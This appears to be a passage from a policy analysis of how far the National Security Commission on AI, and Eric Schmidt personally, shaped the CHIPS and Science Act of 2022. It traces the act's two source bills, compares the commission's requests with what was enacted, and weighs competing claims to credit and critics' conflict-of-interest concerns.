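The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 is a good test because it contains much of what the commission wanted and many other people also claim credit for it.

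### Two bills that became one act

The act has two halves with separate origins. One half pays companies to make computer chips in the United States, and the other authorizes more spending on scientific research.

The research half of the act came first, as a plan that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate minority leader, described at the commission's own conference on November 5, 2019. The plan was to spend $100 billion over five years on research into AI, quantum computing and other technologies. *Schumer Floats Proposal for Major New Research-Funding Entity* (Thomas, 2019) reports that Schumer said he had received input from Schmidt and invited the audience to send him more ideas through the commission. The commission made no formal recommendations until March 2020, so the plan cannot have come from one of them.

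Bloomberg Law's *Gym Discussion Forges Unusual Senate Alliance to Pass China Bill* (2021) traces the idea to a conversation between Schumer and Todd Young, a Republican senator, in the Senate gym. They introduced it as the Endless Frontier Act in May 2020. The bill would have given $100 billion to a new technology directorate at the National Science Foundation, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *Proposed “Endless Frontiers Act” Includes $100 Billion Funding Over 5 Years*.

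The chip half of the act began in June 2020 with the CHIPS for America Act. Senators John Cornyn, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it on June 10, and Representatives Michael McCaul, a Republican, and Doris Matsui, a Democrat, introduced a House version the next day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Creating Helpful Incentives to Produce Semiconductors for America Act* (2020) offered a tax credit of 40 percent on chip factories and equipment through 2024, falling to 30 percent in 2025, 20 percent in 2026 and nothing after that. The commission endorsed the bill in October. Congress put the bill's grant and research programs into the FY2021 NDAA, as sections 9901 to 9908, but did not fund them or include the tax credit.

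On the commission's behalf, Schmidt asked Congress in February 2021 for a 40 percent tax credit, grants for factories, and $12 billion over five years for chip research and infrastructure. Fifteen senators had just written to the White House asking for help funding the new programs, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Eric Schmidt Warns Congress* (2021). The foundation itself had published broadly similar advice in December 2020.

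The sponsors reintroduced the Endless Frontier Act in April 2021, with $10 billion for regional technology hubs. In May the Senate made it part of a much larger China competition bill, the United States Innovation and Competition Act, which passed on June 8. The House passed its own version in February 2022, and the chambers spent months trying to reconcile the two bills.

By July 2022, it seemed possible that Congress would pass the chip subsidies on their own. Roger Wicker, the senior Republican on the Senate commerce committee, was among the senators who opposed a bill that did not also cover research, according to Roll Call's *How the CHIPS-Plus bill grew by nearly 1,000 pages* (2022). The final bill covered both subsidies and research. The Senate passed it 64 to 33, and President Biden signed it on August 9.

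### What the commission asked for and what Congress enacted

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Final Recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI* (2021) summarizes the final report's requests on chips, which included at least $15 billion to subsidize factories. The commission also wanted a new National Technology Foundation to work alongside the National Science Foundation, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported in March 2021. The table compares these requests, and the research money that Schmidt sought in February, with the act as described in the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) and *Three Cheers for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022!* (2022), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank.

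| Request in early 2021 | Act of 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40% tax credit for chip manufacturing | 25% | Weaker |
| At least $15 billion to subsidize factories | $39 billion in manufacturing incentives | More than asked |
| $12 billion over five years for chip research and infrastructure | $11 billion for research, plus a $2 billion defense fund | About as asked |
| A separate National Technology Foundation | A technology directorate inside the National Science Foundation | Weaker |

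The commission did well on content. In 2025, Congress moved closer to the commission's figure for the tax credit by raising the rate to 35 percent for projects that come into use from 2026. McCaul and Matsui's bill would have paid only 20 percent in 2026.

The 40 percent figure appeared in McCaul and Matsui's bill nine months before the commission's final report, so it was not the commission's idea. Both the bill and the commission proposed making the credit refundable, so that a company could collect it even if it owed little tax. The enacted credit is in section 48D of the tax code, according to ITIF's *Extend the Semiconductor-Sector Investment Credit* (2024), and the 2020 bill used the same section number. This is only weak evidence of shared wording, because 48D was the next free number. If either the commission or the bill's sponsors copied text on the credit from the other, it was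 probably the commission.

The research agency is more revealing because the commission and the bill's sponsors wanted different things. The commission proposed a separate foundation, while the Endless Frontier Act had proposed a directorate inside the existing National Science Foundation. Congress chose the directorate, although ITIF had also lobbied for a separate agency.

Congress has not provided all the money that the research half of the act authorized. Goetzel's *The Untold Story of the CHIPS and Science Act* puts the shortfall for three research agencies in fiscal year 2024 at roughly $7.5 billion, out of $26.8 billion authorized. By 2024 the regional technology hubs had received 5 percent of the $10 billion authorized for them.

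The chip half of the act included funding, but the Commerce Department has not spent it all as planned. GAO, Congress's auditing office, reported in 2026 that the department had paid out $13.1 billion of $31.5 billion in direct funding for manufacturers. It had also canceled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion for research, and had no plan or timeline for fully meeting the law's requirements. The research program would still count as a success in a tally of enacted provisions.

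### Counting the chip incentives once or twice

Congress authorized the chip incentives in the FY2021 NDAA and funded them in the CHIPS and Science Act, so a tally that covers both laws could count them twice. GAO treats them as one program, which the first law authorized and the second amended.

The commission arguably deserves credit for two successes, because it made two requests and Congress granted each in a separate law. It endorsed the bill in October 2020 and asked for the money in 2021. A fair count would then include both requests in the denominator, since counting two successes for a single item would inflate the share.

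It is better to count the incentives only once when judging how much of the commission's advice became law. Congress authorized them without money in January 2021, but the commission wanted factories, and an unfunded program would not have built any. The recommendation was fully met on paper in August 2022, when the CHIPS and Science Act funded the incentives. Adding that law's provisions to Northrop's earlier figure of 54 could therefore count the incentives twice.

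### The case for strong influence

In July 2021, a year before the final act, Schmidt told Nikkei Asia that the commission had "played a big role" in getting the Senate's competition bill through that chamber, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* (2023). Northrop wrote in June 2022 that the commission's report had "heavily influenced" the competition bill, but did not name the provisions it had shaped.

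Firmer evidence comes from six amendments to the Senate bill that Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, introduced in May 2021, several of them with the Republican Ben Sasse. His office said that they "draw on recommendations" from the commission, both in *Bennet, Sasse Introduce Amendments to U.S. Innovation and Competition Act* (2021) and a week later in *Bennet Introduces Amendments to Strengthen America's Technology Competitiveness* (2021). One would have created a National Reserve Digital Corps, the name the commission had used for its own proposal in July 2020. Another would have created a technology council in the White House.

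This is good evidence that the commission influenced Bennet, but little evidence that it influenced the act. None of his amendments dealt with chip subsidies or the size of research budgets. His office also credited some of the ideas to a Colorado AI working group he had led. Bennet and Sasse later reintroduced at least four of the six proposals, including the council, as amendments to the defense act, according to *Bennet, Sasse Seek to Strengthen U.S. Tech Leadership*, from Senator Michael Bennet's office.

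Schmidt's personal influence is easier to document. In 2017 he and the scientist Eric Lander wrote an article praising *Science – The Endless Frontier*, the 1945 government report from which Schumer's bill took its name. The Tech Transparency Project suggests that their article inspired the bill's title. It also reports that Schmidt gave more than $3 million to a political committee associated with Schumer. In April 2021 he and a group of former national security leaders wrote to President Biden supporting the bill and funding for chips.

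But Schmidt's influence is not the same as the commission's. He would probably have lobbied for the bill even if he hadn't chaired the commission. In January 2020 he told a House committee that he was appearing as a "long-time advocate" of federal research spending (Schmidt 2020, *Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*), and he was still writing letters and articles in support of the bill in 2022, when the commission no longer existed.

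### Other claims to the act

Many other people and groups have a claim to credit for the act. ITIF says it played a "pivotal role" in shaping many of the act's key elements, and that the regional technology hubs came directly from its work. The Tech Transparency Project sees a resemblance between the hubs and America's Frontier Fund, a nonprofit investment fund that Schmidt helped finance and a former commissioner led. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents chip companies, traces the chip half of the act to the first Trump administration. Schumer credited an aide, Gerry Petrella, telling the Senate in March 2023 that the act "wouldn't have happened without" him, according to Statecraft's *How to Pass the CHIPS and Science Act*.

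Most of these people had reasons to overstate their own or their colleagues' role, but the dates are harder to dispute. Sponsors in both parties had introduced the main bills by June 2020, before the commission endorsed the chip bill and well before its final report. A global chip shortage then added to the pressure, and Thomas wrote in March 2021 that it was partly responsible for the "considerable bipartisan support" for funding the chip programs.

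Congress would probably have passed something close to this act without the commission. The commission may have helped by giving senators who already wanted the bill an official, bipartisan argument that chips were a matter of national security. That could have won some votes, but there is no sign that any senator changed sides because of it.

### Critics who also see a large influence

Some critics agree that the commission was powerful and object to it for that reason. Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, a research center at New York University, called it "an extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body" whose advice could bring large technology companies hundreds of millions of dollars. Bajraktari replied that most of the 15 commissioners came from outside the technology industry and that the group had consulted hundreds of companies and academics. Whittaker was speaking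 to WIRED in 2021, before the CHIPS and Science Act passed, and the examples in the article, *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security*, mostly concern Pentagon contracts. The article gives the commission's own count of 19 recommendations, so it is probably not the source of The Batch's "over 190 laws".

The Tech Transparency Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, found that Schmidt's family foundation held shares in several chip companies, including Nvidia, Micron and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. Less than three weeks after Biden signed the act, a company that Schmidt chaired joined a $4 million investment in a chip start-up.

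The investments show that Schmidt had a financial interest in the industry, but the Project's account of his influence is less reliable. It lists the chip subsidies among the core provisions of the Endless Frontier Act, which was a research bill. This makes Schmidt's early advice to Schumer look like advice on chip subsidies.

Schmidt's spokesperson told the Project that he had "volunteered his time" on government committees under both parties and had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements". A spokesperson had earlier told Wired that Pentagon lawyers reviewed his ethics paperwork. The public cannot check this, because the government withheld all 38 pages of his financial disclosure when EPIC requested it, according to Winters. America's Frontier Fund said it had neither applied for nor received money under the act. Northrop found no evidence that the government had favored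 any company in which Schmidt had invested.

The critics' view does not independently confirm that the commission had a large influence. They had a reason to present it as dangerous, just as Schmidt had a reason to present it as effective, and both relied on much the same evidence, including the commission's own count of its successes. Any conflict of interest would exist whether or not the advice changed what Congress did, because Schmidt was advising Congress to subsidize an industry in which he had investments.
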